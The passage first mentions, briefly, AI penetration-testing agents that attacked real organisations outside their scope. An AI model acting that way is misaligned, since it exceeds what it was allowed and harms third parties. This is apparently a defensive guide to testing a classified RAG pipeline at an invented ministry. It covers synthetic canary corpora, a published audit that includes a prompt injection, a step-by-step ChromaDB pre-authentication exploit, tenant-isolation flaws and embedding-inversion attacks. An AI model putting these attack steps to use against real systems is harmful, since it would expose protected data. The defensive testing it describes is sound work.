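Neither scheme guarantees skill with language models, and a team without that skill might test the web server competently but never look at the retriever. The CHECK standard requires a team with the right mix of expertise for the target's technologies, but its annexes cover only infrastructure and web applications. In August 2026 CREST, an industry body that accredits security firms, launched a standard and accreditation for companies that test generative AI systems. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports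 that buyers had lacked a recognised way to judge such expertise. The accreditation is too new to have much of a record, so a ministry should also ask for examples of earlier work on RAG.

### A faithful copy to attack

ANSSI recommends running penetration tests on a test or pre-production environment where possible, and the other audits on the production environment. Testers who use a copy must verify that it is comparable to production and that their results apply there.

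The ministry's test copy uses the same parser version, chunk settings, embedding model, language model, prompt template, filters and access rules as the production system. The team records a version number or file fingerprint for each, so anyone can later check what the test covered. The copy has different documents and user accounts, and no connection to live systems. Before ingestion, a configuration audit of the still-empty production system can confirm that its settings match the tested ones.

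Small differences between the test setup and the real pipeline can change the result. *LeakDojo* (2026), a study of leaks from RAG systems, treats each document as a single unit with no overlaps, although ordinary pipelines often use overlapping chunks. This simplifies measurement in research, but a ministry's test that did the same would miss an overlap that copies the last lines of a TOP SECRET paragraph into a chunk labelled SECRET.

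The copy needs protection too, because an attacker who controlled the ministry's test bench could make an insecure pipeline pass. In one of ANSSI's attack scenarios for AI systems, an intruder takes over an outside service used for pre-deployment tests and feeds false results into the software release process.

### The synthetic corpus

The test copy holds 9,000 invented documents in nine groups. Each of the three levels has one group in LANTERN, one in MERIDIAN and one in no compartment.

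| Level | No compartment | LANTERN | MERIDIAN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIDENTIAL | 3,600 | 600 | 600 | 4,800 |
| SECRET | 1,800 | 900 | 600 | 3,300 |
| TOP SECRET | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |

Every group includes 20 canary documents, 180 in all. Each canary contains a random eight-character string disguised as something ordinary, such as an equipment serial number. Each character is one of 32 symbols, which gives about 1.1 trillion (32⁸) possible strings, so a language model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. Each canary also contains an invented fact that appears nowhere else, because a model may paraphrase a passage and leave out the string.

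The team queries each canary from an account entitled to read it, to confirm that the pipeline can retrieve it. If that account doesn't get the string back, its absence from an unauthorized account's answers isn't evidence that access controls work. The team keeps the register of canary strings outside the pipeline so that nobody ingests it by mistake.

To make the corpus resemble the real collection, cleared staff first measure that collection on the system where it is already stored. They count documents by format, length, label and age, and note how often scans are crooked or markings are missing. A security officer checks these statistics, since even the number of MERIDIAN documents may be sensitive, and only the statistics then go to the people who write the corpus. The writers match them, so if 30% of the ministry's TOP SECRET files are scanned pages with a stamp in the header, 30%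 of the invented ones should be too. They can take vocabulary from published defence reports and old declassified files, and invent code names that follow the ministry's habits.

Published research gives little help here because most of it uses harmless text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, found that most relied on standard question-answering datasets with little sensitive content. Public datasets also have no classification labels, so tests on them can't reveal labelling errors.

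It is tempting to have a language model rewrite real documents, but this can carry secrets into the corpus. ANSSI warns that attackers may be able to recover original information from synthetic data. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, includes a simple measure of the problem:

leaked entities (%) = (real entities that appear in the synthetic text / all entities in the original text) × 100

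The entity overlap rate is the share of names in the ministry's files, such as those of people, places and projects, that also appear in the corpus. If the files contain 4,000 names and 12 turn up in the corpus, the rate is 0.3%. Someone has to look at all 12, because a shared surname could be a coincidence but a shared code name probably isn't. A second measure counts how often a name reappears with its surrounding words, which is harder to attribute to coincidence. Staff must run both checks on the classified network because the list of names is classified. Writing the corpus from public material avoids most of the risk of overlap.

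*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), which built a synthetic company archive of 511,962 documents, shows the limits of generated text. Some documents had faults such as malformed metadata and had to be removed by hand. Timestamps that should have looked random came out as round numbers, and company names drifted towards variants of "ACME". The archive lacked email threads with quoted replies and pages with embedded tables. Many documents mentioned staff who weren't in the organisation chart, and the documents fitted together less well than the smaller core that the project wrote with more care.

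These flaws matter to an attacker. An email thread may quote a SECRET message inside a CONFIDENTIAL reply, which is the sort of file that a splitter mislabels. The ministry's writers should make several hundred such files by hand, including documents in both compartments and reports with a more highly classified annex. Handmade files still can't reproduce decades of cross-references, or the conclusions that someone could draw from the real files together. The test corpus is also small. A planted document has fewer competitors for a place in the results among 9,000 documents than it would among millions, so the team should repeat some tests with a larger corpus of filler.

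The team also has to record where its corpus came from. *Mind the Hook* (2026), an audit of privacy defences for RAG, had to use its logs to work out how one of its collections was made. The software had looked for a dataset and then a folder, neither of which existed, and then generated 50 artificial emails containing the surnames of real Enron executives. A model that prints one of those surnames might be repeating a document or recalling its training. The audit used an invented canary to check its email measurements, and it describes its other comparisons as readings from a detection rule, not validated estimates of leakage.

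### Stage by stage

With the corpus loaded, the testers attack each component separately.

| Stage | Test on the ministry's corpus | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Load scans, hidden text and damaged markings | Extracted text beside the original page |
| Chunking | Compare each chunk's label with its source passage | List of missing or wrong labels |
| Embedding | Watch where the text travels | Network records and service logs |
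| Vector store | Log in with each service account and read what it allows | Canaries visible to each account |
| Retrieval | Query all nine groups from every type of user | A grid of what came back |
| Prompt assembly | Capture the full prompt | Chunks that the user may not read |
| Generation | Give the model planted chunks directly | Share of attempts in which it follows them |
| Output | Search answers, links, logs and connected tools | Every place where a canary appeared |

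The retrieval grid needs 12 test accounts. Each clearance level has one account in no compartment, one in LANTERN, one in MERIDIAN and one in both. Twelve accounts and nine groups give 108 pairs, of which the access rules allow 48 and forbid 60. The test covers both kinds because a retriever that returned nothing would pass all 60 forbidden pairs but fail the 48 allowed ones. For example, the account with SECRET clearance in LANTERN should reach four groups containing 80 canaries, and any of the other 100 canaries in its results is a finding.

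Testing the components separately also shows which one stopped an attack. Suppose the fisheries officer asks about a TOP SECRET patrol plan and the model refuses to answer. If the captured prompt contains the plan, the retriever failed, and testers who saw only the final answer would wrongly record a pass. Only the model's refusal kept the plan from the officer, and a new model or a better-worded question could expose it.

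The testers should keep going after a refusal. *Protection Is Not One Event* found very few papers that tested defences against attackers who adapt and ask follow-up questions, so a published success rate may understate what a patient attacker could do. Answers also vary between attempts, so the team has to record every attempt, including the failures, to calculate an attack success rate.

### Attacks across stages

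The testers then start from each of the four profiles and use whatever they gain. One chain of events at the ministry involves no malice. An analyst in LANTERN asks about a radar station and gets a correct answer with SECRET details. She pastes it into a planning note and saves the note in a shared CONFIDENTIAL folder. The pipeline reads the folder overnight and labels the new chunks CONFIDENTIAL. The next day, the fisheries officer's question retrieves one of them.

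Classified material can leak through the pipeline even when every component passes its own test. Suppose a user saves a generated answer in a CONFIDENTIAL folder, although the answer draws on more highly classified documents. The retriever checked her clearance correctly, and the chunker correctly copies the folder's label when the answer is ingested. An officer cleared only for CONFIDENTIAL can then retrieve the answer. To test the whole chain, the team puts a canary (a unique string) in a highly classified document, repeats these steps, and searches for the string from the officer's account. The remedy might be to keep generated answers out of ingestion, or to give each answer the highest label among its sources and make the label follow any copy.

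NCSC requires tests of the trust between systems with different security procedures, and such chains are likely to form where those systems meet. At the ministry, data passes from one group of people to another through the contractor's folder, the log viewer and the nightly ingestion job, so those are the places to look.

### A published example

The Ask Astro audit is a useful model because Trail of Bits published both the flaws and the reasoning. Ask Astro is a chatbot that gives technical support for software that schedules data-processing jobs, and its developers intended it as a reference design. The auditors traced how it ingests documents and answers questions, examined the source code, and reported four issues.

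The most serious finding, rated high, was that the application never checked whether its sources still existed. An attacker could post a false discussion on a public forum just before the scheduled ingestion and delete it straight afterwards. Moderators would see nothing, but the text would stay in the vector store.

Another flaw, rated low, let people forge conversations. The application joined each GitHub issue (a public problem report) and its comments into one block of text, so a comment in the right format could pass for a separate thread with an official author. A faulty clean-up rule also let a later commenter hide earlier comments. The developers have fixed this flaw.

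A medium-severity bug in the vector database's client library could let a specially written query fetch documents from a second collection. The library's developers have fixed that too. The fourth issue, rated low, was a prompt injection that could make the model generate many extra versions of a question and run up costs. It couldn't change the final answer, because the application used the reworded questions only for searching.

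Only one of the four was a prompt injection. The other three were in ordinary software that moves and stores text, and a test confined to the chat window could have missed the deletion problem. The database bug was rated medium only for installations that keep public and private collections on the same infrastructure. If the ministry stored LANTERN and MERIDIAN as two collections in one database, the bug could breach the boundary between the two compartments and would deserve a higher rating.

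The audit gives no success rates, so a ministry can't use it to estimate how often attacks succeed. It covered a public tool with public documents, so there were no clearances or compartments to test, and the model and library versions are now out of date.

Published audits of other named RAG applications seem uncommon. The Japan AI Safety Institute red-teamed a RAG system to add practical detail to the testing guide it had issued in September 2024. Tests of classified pipelines would rarely become public. In Britain, the customer keeps the reports on systems at SECRET and above and shows them to NCSC on request.

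### Automated and AI-run testing

Some of this work is too repetitive for people. Testing each of the 60 forbidden pairs in 50 phrasings, ten times each, takes 30,000 queries. At five seconds a query, a script can run them in about 42 hours, or over a weekend. ANSSI names several open-source toolkits for automated attacks on the model. OWASP publishes an eight-phase manual for testing generative AI and a second-quarter 2026 survey of the tools on sale.

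A script that searches for canary strings will miss a paraphrase, and a person has to decide whether an odd result matters. Under the French rules, a fully automated audit doesn't count as an audit. NCSC allows scanning tools, but a report that relies heavily on them without interpretation does not meet its standard.

AI models can now do some of the interpretation as well. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test with US intelligence agencies. The official said this didn't mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing, citing the head of the National Security Agency as saying the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The agency declined to comment.

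Possible flaws still need checking, since some may be unreachable behind another control, while a confirmed exploit shows that an attacker could get the radar report, so the two would justify very different reports. The official was anonymous and the senator was speaking second-hand, so it is unclear from the public record whether there was a break-in or only a list of possible flaws. The record does suggest that a ministry that declines to use AI in its tests may miss flaws that a foreign service with similar models would find quickly.

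An AI agent running a penetration test can attack the wrong system. In 2026 agents in misconfigured tests attacked real organisations, so a written instruction to stay in scope is not enough. The ministry's agent should run on a network with no route to the internet or to live systems, using accounts that exist only in the test copy. A person should approve each exploit that could cause damage, and the logs should go to a server that the agent can't write to except by sending logs. The agent's model also processes every finding, so it must run on a system approved for the report's classification.

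### Report, repair and retest

The French rules require the report to give each vulnerability its own identifier, with evidence, the attacker profile, the conditions for the attack, and whether the testers tried it and what happened. For a RAG pipeline, the entry also needs the software versions and the number of attempts. NCSC requires a rating of high, medium, low or informational that accounts for the impact on the particular customer. Both countries require a summary for non-technical readers, who at the ministry include the authorising official. The official needs this context to distinguish minor flaws from those that justify refusing authorisation.

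Testers should tell the customer about urgent findings before delivering the report. At the higher PASSI level, the team leader briefs the customer at the end of every day and includes any flaw found that day that could create a critical risk. The report must also record what limited the test. If the customer insists on an unsuitable test, such as one at the wrong stage of a project, a CHECK company must record its advice and the customer's decision.

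Although all the documents in the test are invented, the findings may need classification. Instructions for reading LANTERN files from a fisheries officer's account are harmless while the store holds only invented documents, but if the flaw isn't fully repaired, they could be used to read real secrets once those are ingested. The ministry should settle the marking before testing starts, as the French scoping note requires, so that testers know where they may write their notes. ANSSI recommends *Diffusion Restreinte* as the marking for reports at the higher PASSI level, and a TOP SECRET pipeline could well need a higher one. If the ministry forgets to classify the report, its developers may email it over an unclassified network. The ministry also has to keep the report out of the pipeline's own source folders.

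Developers then repair the flaws, ideally at their source. If the retriever returned a forbidden chunk, a filter that removes serial numbers from answers will hide the canaries without fixing the retriever. The retest should therefore use new canaries with strings in a different format. The testers repeat the original attack, try variations on it, and rerun the full grid of 108 pairs, because a stricter access check can lock out people who are entitled to read a document. Without a retest, the official has only the developers' word that the repairs work, and ANSSI recommends that the same firm do it.

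Finally, the testers remove the accounts, tools and planted files they created, and the ministry checks that all of these are gone. NCSC makes the customer responsible for this check. As part of it, the ministry can search the production servers for all 180 original canary strings and their replacements, and should find none.

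## What can an attacker take from the embedding service and the vector store?

An attacker who controls the vector store's server can usually copy every chunk as readable text without decoding the embeddings. Decoding is needed when the attacker gets only embeddings, for instance from an index file or a cache that holds no text. The embedding service is a separate target because it handles the text of every chunk and question, and an attacker can use it to help decode embeddings stolen elsewhere.

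### The ChromaDB flaw

ChromaDB is an open-source vector store with about 13 million downloads a month. Its Python server had a flaw, CVE-2026-45829, that let anyone who could reach it over the network take it over without logging in. Tonglet (2026), who works for the AI security vendor HiddenLayer, explained the attack in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*.

The flaw began as a convenience. Different collections of documents may need different embedding models, so ChromaDB lets the program that creates a collection name the model to use. The server then downloads that model from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can publish one. Some models come with program code of their own, and a setting in the request can permit that code to run. The server accepted the setting from any caller. An attack goes like this:

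1. The attacker publishes a model that contains hostile code.
2. The attacker asks the server to create a collection with that model, and supplies no credentials.
3. The server downloads the model and loads it, which runs the code.
4. The server checks the credentials, finds none and rejects the request.

To an outside observer, the attack looks like a failed request, but by then the attacker can read everything the server process can reach, including stored data, passwords and the keys to other services. At the Ministry of Maritime Security, the attacker could read every chunk in LANTERN and MERIDIAN at all three levels, regardless of the retriever's access rules.

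Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45829* gives the flaw a preliminary score of 10 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, requires no account or user action, and seriously damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. OSV's *Vulnerability Database*, a public catalogue of flaws in open-source software, lists it at 9.3, which is also critical.

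The flaw entered ChromaDB's Python server in version 1.0.0. Tonglet searched for ChromaDB servers on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found that 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later. The vulnerable share is smaller by an unknown amount, because the 73% includes installations of ChromaDB's other server, which is written in Rust and doesn't have the flaw. The project's ready-made Docker packages have used the Rust server since 1.0.0. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* therefore overstates the exposure when it reports 73% as the share of internet-accessible deployments that are affected. The figure also leaves out servers on private networks, where a ministry would put its own.

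There is no public sign of a fix. HiddenLayer first wrote to ChromaDB's developers on 17 February 2026, tried three more times through various channels, and published on 18 May without a reply. According to SecurityWeek, an independent researcher says he reported the same flaw in November 2025 and also received no reply. In mid-June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) listed every version from 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected, with no solution available. That month, pepy.tech's *chromadb*, a page of download statistics, still showed version 1.5.9 as the latest release. It had come out on 5 May, before the disclosure. A later version may have fixed the flaw. A ministry that plans to use ChromaDB should repeat the attack on the exact version it will install, because a release note doesn't prove that a fix works.

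Tonglet recommends using the Rust server or letting only trusted machines reach the Python server's port. The full fix is to check credentials before loading anything and to strip the dangerous settings from the request. On an isolated network, the server couldn't reach Hugging Face, so the published attack would fail at the download. But many such networks keep an internal library of approved models, and an attacker who could add a malicious model to it might be able to load that one instead.

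### The flaws that remain after login

Checking credentials first would not fix a related flaw, CVE-2026-45833. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes how a logged-in user with permission to update a collection can change its embedding model to a hostile one, which the server loads after checking the login. HiddenLayer rates this flaw 9.4 on CVSS 4.0, whose scores aren't directly comparable with those of CVSS 3.1. The flaw goes back further, to software version 0.4.17. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026), a record from 10 September, lists 1.5.9 as the last affected version but doesn't name a fixed one.

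The ministry's ingestion service might well have the update permission, since it maintains the collections. An attacker who stole the service's password would then be able to control the server as well as alter documents.

Four more ChromaDB flaws weaken the separation between tenants, the partitions that let several groups share one database. The ministry might make LANTERN one tenant and MERIDIAN another. Each flaw has a severity of 8.8, and each requires a login:

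- **Lookup by identifier (CVE-2026-45830).** Every collection has a long identifier. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) reports that a user who supplies a valid one can read, change or delete that collection's data, whichever tenant owns it. The database skips the tenant check when it has an identifier to search by.
- **The same lookup in the Rust server (CVE-2026-8828).** HiddenLayer found the fault in all of the Rust server's database back ends, including the one behind ChromaDB's own cloud service.
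- **Permissions without a place (CVE-2026-45831).** According to HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026), the only role-based permission checker built into ChromaDB asks whether a user may read, but never which tenant they may read from. The official documentation uses this checker in all its examples.
- **The old interface (CVE-2026-45832).** ChromaDB still answers requests in an older format, which administrators can't switch off. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) found that these requests reach the permission checker with the tenant left blank, so even a well-written replacement checker can't enforce the boundary.

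The Rust server is therefore the safer choice against takeover, but it doesn't keep tenants apart. A collection's identifier is long and random, so an attacker is unlikely to guess it. But identifiers aren't handled as secrets, and they appear in logs, configuration files and error messages. If the MERIDIAN negotiator's account could contact the database directly, she might need only one line from a shared log to reach a LANTERN collection. The Ask Astro auditors found a different bug that also let a query cross from one collection to another. Given these flaws, a separate database server with its own credentials for each compartment is a much better boundary than a tenant label.

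All these advisories come from one company, which has a commercial interest in alarming findings about AI software. But they quote the faulty lines of code, so anyone can check the claims, and an independent researcher had already reported the most serious flaw. Public database entries mostly repeat the original descriptions, so they add little independent evidence.

A vulnerable version number doesn't by itself show that an installation is exposed. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* explains that the company's AI products include a vulnerable copy of ChromaDB but don't run the affected server by default. One product uses ChromaDB only as a code library, and another uses the vector stores Milvus and pgvector. A scanner that reads version numbers would flag both, so the testers have to find out which components run and which of those accept connections. The number of flaws found in ChromaDB doesn't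 show that its competitors are safer, since researchers may have examined them less, so the same tests apply to any vector store.

### Parsers, gateways and chat interfaces

An attacker may also reach the same data through flaws in the software around the store. Microsoft's document parser, MarkItDown, has a version that runs as a server for AI applications to call. The Hacker News' *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft* (2026) reports that the security firm BlueRock found this server would fetch any address a caller gave it, including files and internal web pages. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker uses a trusted server to send requests that the attacker couldn't send directly. On some Amazon cloud machines, the MarkItDown server could fetch the machine's temporary credentials from an internal address. A parser only needs to read files from the ingestion folder,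 so the ministry can block its access to everything else.

Chainlit, a framework for building chatbots, had two flaws. One let a logged-in user read any file the application could read, including the list of settings where many programs keep their keys. The second was another request forgery. Zafran Security reported both on 23 November 2025, and the developers fixed them a month later, on 24 December, in version 2.9.4. ChromaDB's developers, by contrast, had not answered HiddenLayer after three months. Before choosing a product for a classified pipeline, it is worth finding out whether its supplier answers security reports.

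Some installations are open because nobody changed a default. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from applications to language models and holds the keys to those models. The security firm Wiz tried an example administrator key on 3,074 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted it. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that this access exposed the gateways' keys for model providers and, in tests, led to cloud accounts. A tester can try the example key in seconds. The 9.6% figure isn't an estimate for a ministry, because internet-facing gateways may be less carefully run than government ones.

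An attack can also come from the model server. Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface, has a feature that connects a user's browser to an outside model server. In versions up to 0.6.34, a hostile server could send back code that ran in the user's browser and took over the account. With certain further permissions, the attacker could also run code on the Open WebUI server. TechRadar's *This WebUI vulnerability allows remote code execution* rates the flaw's severity at 8 out of 10 and reports that version 0.6.35 fixed it. The feature is off by default, and the attacker must trick the victim into adding the hostile server. The ministry can leave the feature off and restrict the interface to the ministry's own model server.

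### What to test in the software

These cases suggest five tests, which the ministry can run on its copy before anyone looks at an embedding.

| Weakness | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the login check | Send requests without credentials that would make the server contact a listening machine on the test network | Any contact, even if the server then rejects the request |
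| Default settings | Try every example password and key in the product's documentation, and list every interface that answers | A default works, or an unused interface is open |
| Outbound connections | Record all attempted connections during start-up, ingestion and search | A destination that isn't on the data-flow map |
| Secrets held by the process | List every key, password and file that each server process can read | The process can read a secret that it doesn't need |
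| Separation of tenants | Try to read, add, change and delete data in other tenants' collections | Any attempt succeeds |

The first test needs the listening machine because ChromaDB's reply alone would look like a pass.

For the fourth test, the team can leave fake keys where the server keeps its real ones. If anyone later uses a fake key, the team knows that it leaked and from which process. The test also shows what a takeover would expose. If a vector store holds only its own database password, an attacker can reach one collection of documents. If it also holds the backup server's password, the attacker can reach every backup too.

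The tenant test checks that each service account can reach only its own tenant's collections. Suppose the ministry stores its nine document groups as nine collections in three tenants (LANTERN, MERIDIAN and everything else), and each tenant has one service account. Each account should reach three collections and fail on the other six, which makes 18 forbidden pairs of account and collection. The script tries four operations on each pair through both the old and the new interface, making 18 × 4 × 2 = 144 attempts that should all fail. It should supply the correct collection identifier every time, since an attacker may have found one. The script also makes the 72 permitted attempts to confirm that the database is working.

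### How embedding inversion works

Embedding inversion reconstructs text from its embedding. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 papers, treats it as an attack on the retriever that aims to steal what the embeddings contain. The best-known method, Vec2Text, comes from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023). Earlier attacks had mostly recovered loose words, but Vec2Text often recovered whole sentences in the right order.

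There is no key that turns an embedding back into text. The attacker instead looks for a text that produces the same embedding:

1. **Propose.** A language model trained for this purpose reads the stolen embedding and writes a first guess at the text.
2. **Embed.** The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model that the pipeline uses.
3. **Compare.** The attacker measures how far the guess's embedding is from the stolen one.
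4. **Correct.** A second trained model reads the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess.
5. **Repeat.** The attacker goes back to step 2 until the guesses stop improving.

The attacker searches for the text x that maximizes cos(φ(x), e), where φ is the embedding model and e is the stolen embedding.

In the earlier toy example with three-number embeddings, suppose an attacker has stolen the one for the repair schedule, (2, 3, 6). A first guess, about the radar station's budget, has the embedding (3, 6, 2) and a cosine similarity of 36/49 = 0.73 with the stolen one. A second guess mentions repairs, and its embedding, (2, 6, 3), scores 40/49 = 0.82. A third says that repairs will close the station in spring, and its embedding, (4, 4, 7), scores 62/63 = 0.98. The attacker now knows the subject and the season, but the exact dates could still be wrong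 because sentences that differ only in a date have very similar embeddings.

An embedding of 384 numbers has enough capacity to hold the information in a 1,000-character chunk of text. At 32 bits per number, the embedding has 12,288 bits, while the chunk contains about 1,000 bits by Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per character of English. How much of the text an attacker can recover depends on what the embedding model keeps, and developers train these models to keep whatever helps to tell passages apart, including names and places.

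Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts from their embeddings. A token is a word or part of a word, so 32 tokens is about one long sentence. The first guess was almost never exact, so the method corrected it over up to 50 rounds, keeping several candidates at each round. On 128-token texts, with a different embedding model, exact recovery fell to about 8%, though many of the words were still right. In a set of hospital notes, the attack recovered 89% of patients' full names.

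The ministry's 1,000-character chunks are longer than any of these texts, at around 250 tokens each if a token is about four characters. The published results therefore give little reason to expect an attacker to recover whole chunks word for word, but they do give reason to worry about the recovery of names. An enemy service that learns the station, officer and month from the radar report has most of what it wanted.

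### Inversion with less access

To use Vec2Text, an attacker must be able to embed a very large number of texts with the pipeline's own model, first to train the two language models and then to check each guess. Anyone can get a copy of a commercial or open embedding model, but the attack in this form fails if the ministry has trained its own model and keeps it secret.

Three methods from 2025 weaken that protection. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, presents one that can attack any embedding model without training a dedicated inverter. It needs far fewer queries, but the attacker must still be able to embed guesses. It recovers the main meaning of a text more reliably than its wording.

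*ALGEN*, by Chen, Xu and Bjerva, describes an attack that needs only some texts paired with their embeddings. The attacker uses these pairs to work out how to convert the pipeline's embeddings into those of a model the attacker owns, then recovers text from the converted embeddings. One pair was enough for a partly successful attack, and results levelled off at around 1,000 pairs. At the ministry, the contractor who services radar sets would have such pairs if he stole the index, because he wrote some of the documents in it.

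Jha, Zhang and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, describe an attack that needs neither the original embedding model nor paired examples. Different embedding models tend to arrange the same subjects in similar patterns, so an attacker with a large batch of stolen embeddings can train software to align their pattern with that of a known model. In a test on corporate emails, the converted embeddings revealed some information about up to 80% of the messages for some pairs of models. That figure is not comparable to the 92% exact recovery in Vec2Text because it counts partial information, such as a subject or a name.

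| Method | Can the attacker use the pipeline's embedding model? | What else the attacker needs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, for a very large number of texts | Time to train two language models | Short texts often word for word, longer ones in part |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, for a modest number of guesses | Nothing specific to the model | Main meaning |
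| Chen and colleagues | No | Up to about 1,000 texts with their embeddings | Key information |
| Jha and colleagues | No | A large batch of stolen embeddings | Subjects, attributes, some names |

An attacker with less access generally recovers less precise information. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore helps, but it can't be the only protection.

Government documents may also be open to a much simpler attack. Many of them follow templates, so an attacker may know all of a sentence except a detail. If there are 40 radar stations and 12 possible months, the attacker can write all 480 versions of "this station will close for repairs in this month", embed each one and see which comes closest to a stolen embedding. This requires access to the embedding model, but no model training or special skill. How well it works depends on whether the model separates one month from another more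 clearly than it separates the template from the rest of the real chunk, which the ministry can measure directly.

### An inversion test at the ministry

The team draws 100 chunks at random from each of the nine groups in the synthetic corpus, 900 in all, and gives their embeddings to testers who have never seen the text. The testers attack the same 900 embeddings under three conditions:

- **Embeddings only**, as if someone had stolen an index file. They get the rest of the index's embeddings too, since a thief would have taken the whole file.
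- **Embeddings and 1,000 known pairs**, as if the thief had also written or read some of the documents. None of the 900 chunks is among the pairs.
- **Embeddings and the embedding model**, as if the thief had a copy of the model or could send text to the ministry's embedding service.

The testers may train their tools on public documents about defence, but not on the corpus, because the tools could memorise it. Beforehand, someone lists every sensitive detail in each of the 900 chunks, such as people, places, projects, dates, quantities and coordinates.

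Scoring a reconstruction by how many words it matches would be a mistake, because that doesn't measure how much useful information it reveals. Suppose the original sentence is "The radar station at Cape Orrin will close for repairs from 14 to 29 March." A reconstruction that changes only the dates, to "from 12 to 29 May", gets 13 of the 15 words right, or 87%, but an enemy who relied on it would arrive two months late. Another, "Cape Orrin radar shut 14 to 29 March", contains only 7 of the 15 words, or 47%, but reveals which radar will be closed and when.

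The team should therefore score details separately, with two figures:

recall = correct details recovered / all sensitive details in the chunks

precision = correct details recovered / all details the testers proposed

Recall is the share of the sensitive details that the testers recover, and precision is the share of their proposed details that are correct. Suppose the 900 chunks contain 3,600 sensitive details and the testers propose 3,000, of which 900 are correct. Recall is 25% and precision is 30%. An attacker would then have 900 correct details mixed with 2,100 wrong ones. That is still useful to an intelligence service, which can check the details against other sources.

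The team should count near misses in names separately. "Lt Dale" is a wrong reconstruction of "Lt Dace", but someone with a staff list could correct it. Dates, quantities and coordinates should count as recovered only if they match exactly. Near values should have their own column, because a position that is off by one kilometre may be as valuable as the exact one. The eight-character canary strings are a poor measure here because an embedding represents meaning, and a random string has almost none. The strings could be unrecoverable even when the names around them leak.

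The test also needs a baseline, because a language model given only the fact that the corpus concerns coastal radar will guess some details correctly. To measure this, the team can shuffle the embeddings among the chunks, run the testers' tools on them, and score the results in the same way. If shuffled embeddings give a recall of 5% and the real ones give 25%, then about 20 percentage points come from the embeddings.

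A low inversion score shows only that these testers recovered little with the tools and time they had. An attacker can keep stolen embeddings and try again whenever a better method appears. Inversion without the original embedding model became practical within two years of Vec2Text, and secrets often stay classified for decades.

### Noise, encryption and restricted access

The simplest defence adds a small random number to every entry of an embedding before storing it. This makes the text harder to reconstruct, but it also makes search less accurate. Morris and colleagues found that at a noise level of 0.01, retrieval quality fell by only about 2%, while the score for reconstructed text dropped to about 13% of its original value. At 0.1, retrieval stopped working almost completely.

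The usable range is so narrow because the noise adds up across all the entries in an embedding. With 384 entries, it moves the embedding by about √384, or about 19.6, times the noise level. If the embedding has length 1, noise at 0.01 moves it by about 0.2, and its cosine similarity with the clean version is still about 0.98. Noise at 0.1 moves it by about 2, twice its original length, so the result is mostly noise and the similarity falls to about 0.45.

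Noise at 0.01 may protect less than the result suggests, because the inverter in that experiment was trained only on clean embeddings. An attacker who knows about the noise can train on noisy ones. Chen and colleagues tried several defences against their own attack and found none effective. If the ministry adds fresh noise each time it re-embeds its documents, old backups will also hold several noisy versions of the same embedding. Averaging n versions divides the noise by √n, so 25 versions would reduce it fivefold. Noise also affects searches that depend on fine distinctions, such as finding one station's schedule among forty, so the ministry should measure the effect on retrieval with its own questions rather than a public benchmark.

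Different forms of encryption have very different tradeoffs. Encrypting the disks and backups doesn't reduce retrieval quality, and it protects the data if someone steals a drive. It doesn't stop the ChromaDB attack, because the attacker's code runs inside the server, which has to decrypt the data to search it.

In principle, homomorphic encryption closes this gap. It lets a server calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the store could rank chunks without ever holding a readable embedding. Mu and colleagues include it among the defences for RAG. The ranking can stay almost the same as without encryption, but the extra computing time and memory can be severe for a large store. The chunk text needs its own encryption, or the attacker can read it directly.

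Applying one secret rotation to every embedding takes less computation but offers little protection. The rotation leaves the angles between embeddings unchanged, so searches return exactly the same chunks, but the approach of Jha and colleagues relies on that same pattern of angles. An attacker with 384 suitable pairs of original and rotated embeddings can also calculate the rotation exactly by solving a set of linear equations. Other schemes that leave search results unchanged without extra computation may have similar weaknesses.

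Restricting access is the best value of the three. It costs authorised users nothing in retrieval quality, although it does take administrative work. The ministry can do the following:

- Stop the vector store from returning raw embeddings to applications, which need only the text.
- Let only the ingestion service and the retriever call the embedding service, and limit how many texts each may send. This denies an outsider the means to check guesses, unless the model is publicly available.
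- Hide similarity scores from users. If an application withheld a chunk's text but displayed its exact score, a user who knew the embeddings of 384 suitable questions could work out the chunk's embedding from the scores.
- Give each compartment its own store. A search that legitimately covers two compartments then has to query both and merge the results, which is slower but doesn't have to change the ranking if both stores use the same embedding model.

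Protecting the embeddings doesn't replace filtering search results by the user's clearance, because an ordinary user who can retrieve a forbidden chunk can already read it without inverting its embedding. Access restrictions also fail once someone takes over the server, so the ministry needs the software tests whatever it does about the embeddings.

### Classify the embedding like its source

An embedding should carry the same classification as the text it came from, and so should anything built from it, including search indexes, caches and backups. An index that mixes levels should take the highest one. Embeddings of users' questions should also be classified according to their text, because a question such as "When is the station at Cape Orrin out of service?" may itself be sensitive.

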